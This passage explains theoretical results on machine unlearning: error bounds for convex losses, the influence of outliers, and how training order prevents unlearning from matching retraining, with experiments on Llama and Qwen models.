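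These results assume that the loss for each example is smooth and strongly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. They also assume that each example's gradient, excluding a regularisation term shared by all examples, has at most a fixed size. Neural networks generally do not meet these conditions.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, found a mistake in the earlier analysis of accuracy, but their corrected guarantee leaves the $n\sqrt{a}$ capacity intact. They also derive the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee after deleting up to $m$ examples. Up to a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves, it is

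$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}.$$

Retraining from scratch achieves an error of $1/n + (m/n)^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the number deleted. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error added by deletion. For 50,000 examples and 500 deletions, these terms are 0.00002 and 0.0001. Deletion adds less than the sampling error when a request covers fewer than about 224 examples, so a few deletions hardly matter in this setting.

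A method can be noticeably more accurate than retraining only if $\varepsilon$ is large compared with the number of parameters. With ten parameters and $\varepsilon = 24$, the best method reduces the deletion term by a factor of about 55 by usually returning a model close to the original. But an $\varepsilon$ of 24 allows some outcomes to be 26 billion times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so the guarantee is very weak. For models with millions of parameters, retraining is effectively as accurate as the best unlearning method at any useful $\varepsilon$, and the remaining benefit of unlearning is speed.

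In these formulas, $d$ does not measure capacity to memorise. Under the assumptions of Regehr and colleagues, deleting $m$ examples moves the best solution by at most $2Lm/(\mu(n-m))$, where $L$ is the largest possible gradient and $\mu$ the smallest curvature. The effect of any one example therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. If a deep network has memorised a label, however, removing a single image can reverse the network's answer. The theorems show that a high parameter count alone need not make deletion difficult, but they largely exclude the strong memorisation that larger networks make possible.

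Allouah and colleagues prove that, without a limit on the gradients, one extreme example can move even a convex model's solution arbitrarily far, and unlearning it can then take longer than retraining. For example, if a model estimates the average of 1,000 data points, a single value of a million shifts the estimate by about 1,000. Their remedy is to discard the largest and smallest gradient values during the original training, which limits the influence of outliers. In their regression tests, unlearning without this precaution could take ten times as long.

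### When the training order matters

All these results treat the retrained model as well defined, but developers usually train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the final model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The models have enough parameters to fit the data in many ways, and each training stage minimizes squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. Both models then unlearn the same $k$ examples by gradient ascent.

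If $\Delta_0$ is the initial difference between their weights, the difference after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\right)^t \Delta_0,$$

where $X_U$ contains the forget inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. In a direction where each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, the difference is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The theorem assumes that the inputs come from continuous distributions, that no forget input is a combination of the others, and that there are at least as many test inputs as forget inputs. The two models' predictions then drift apart exponentially, so eventually they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

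Giving each model its own target, retrained in its own order, would not prevent the failure. The two targets would be a fixed distance apart, so at least one of the diverging models would eventually miss its target. The result is more open to the objection that gradient ascent on squared error diverges from almost any starting point if run long enough. The theorem gives a number of steps after which matching must fail, but it does not rule out a good match earlier.

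For that reason, Yu and colleagues also looked at the first steps of unlearning in Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets in sequence, with a set of refusals to unsafe requests placed first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. The table shows how much one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal.

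| Position of the refusals in training | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last in training. This fits Lesci and colleagues' finding that language models memorise their most recent training texts most strongly, and is another case in which more recently learned data was harder to remove. Training order also changed the effect of unlearning on accuracy on mathematics problems by more than 20 percentage points for the largest Llama and Qwen models.

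The experiment does not fairly test the effect of model size. The 13- and 14-billion-parameter models forgot much less in most cases, but their unlearning used half the learning rate. The experiment does show that comparing large and small models could be misleading if their training stages came in different orders.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a method cannot always match retraining if it uses only gradients from the forget set and ignores the order of training. Developers can give the method retained data or a record of the training, or they can accept a different goal. Yu and colleagues favour rethinking the definition of unlearning when the training history is unavailable. *Position* (2026) argues for keeping retraining as the definition even when it is unaffordable, and for using another name, such as non-disclosure, when a method only stops a model from revealing something.
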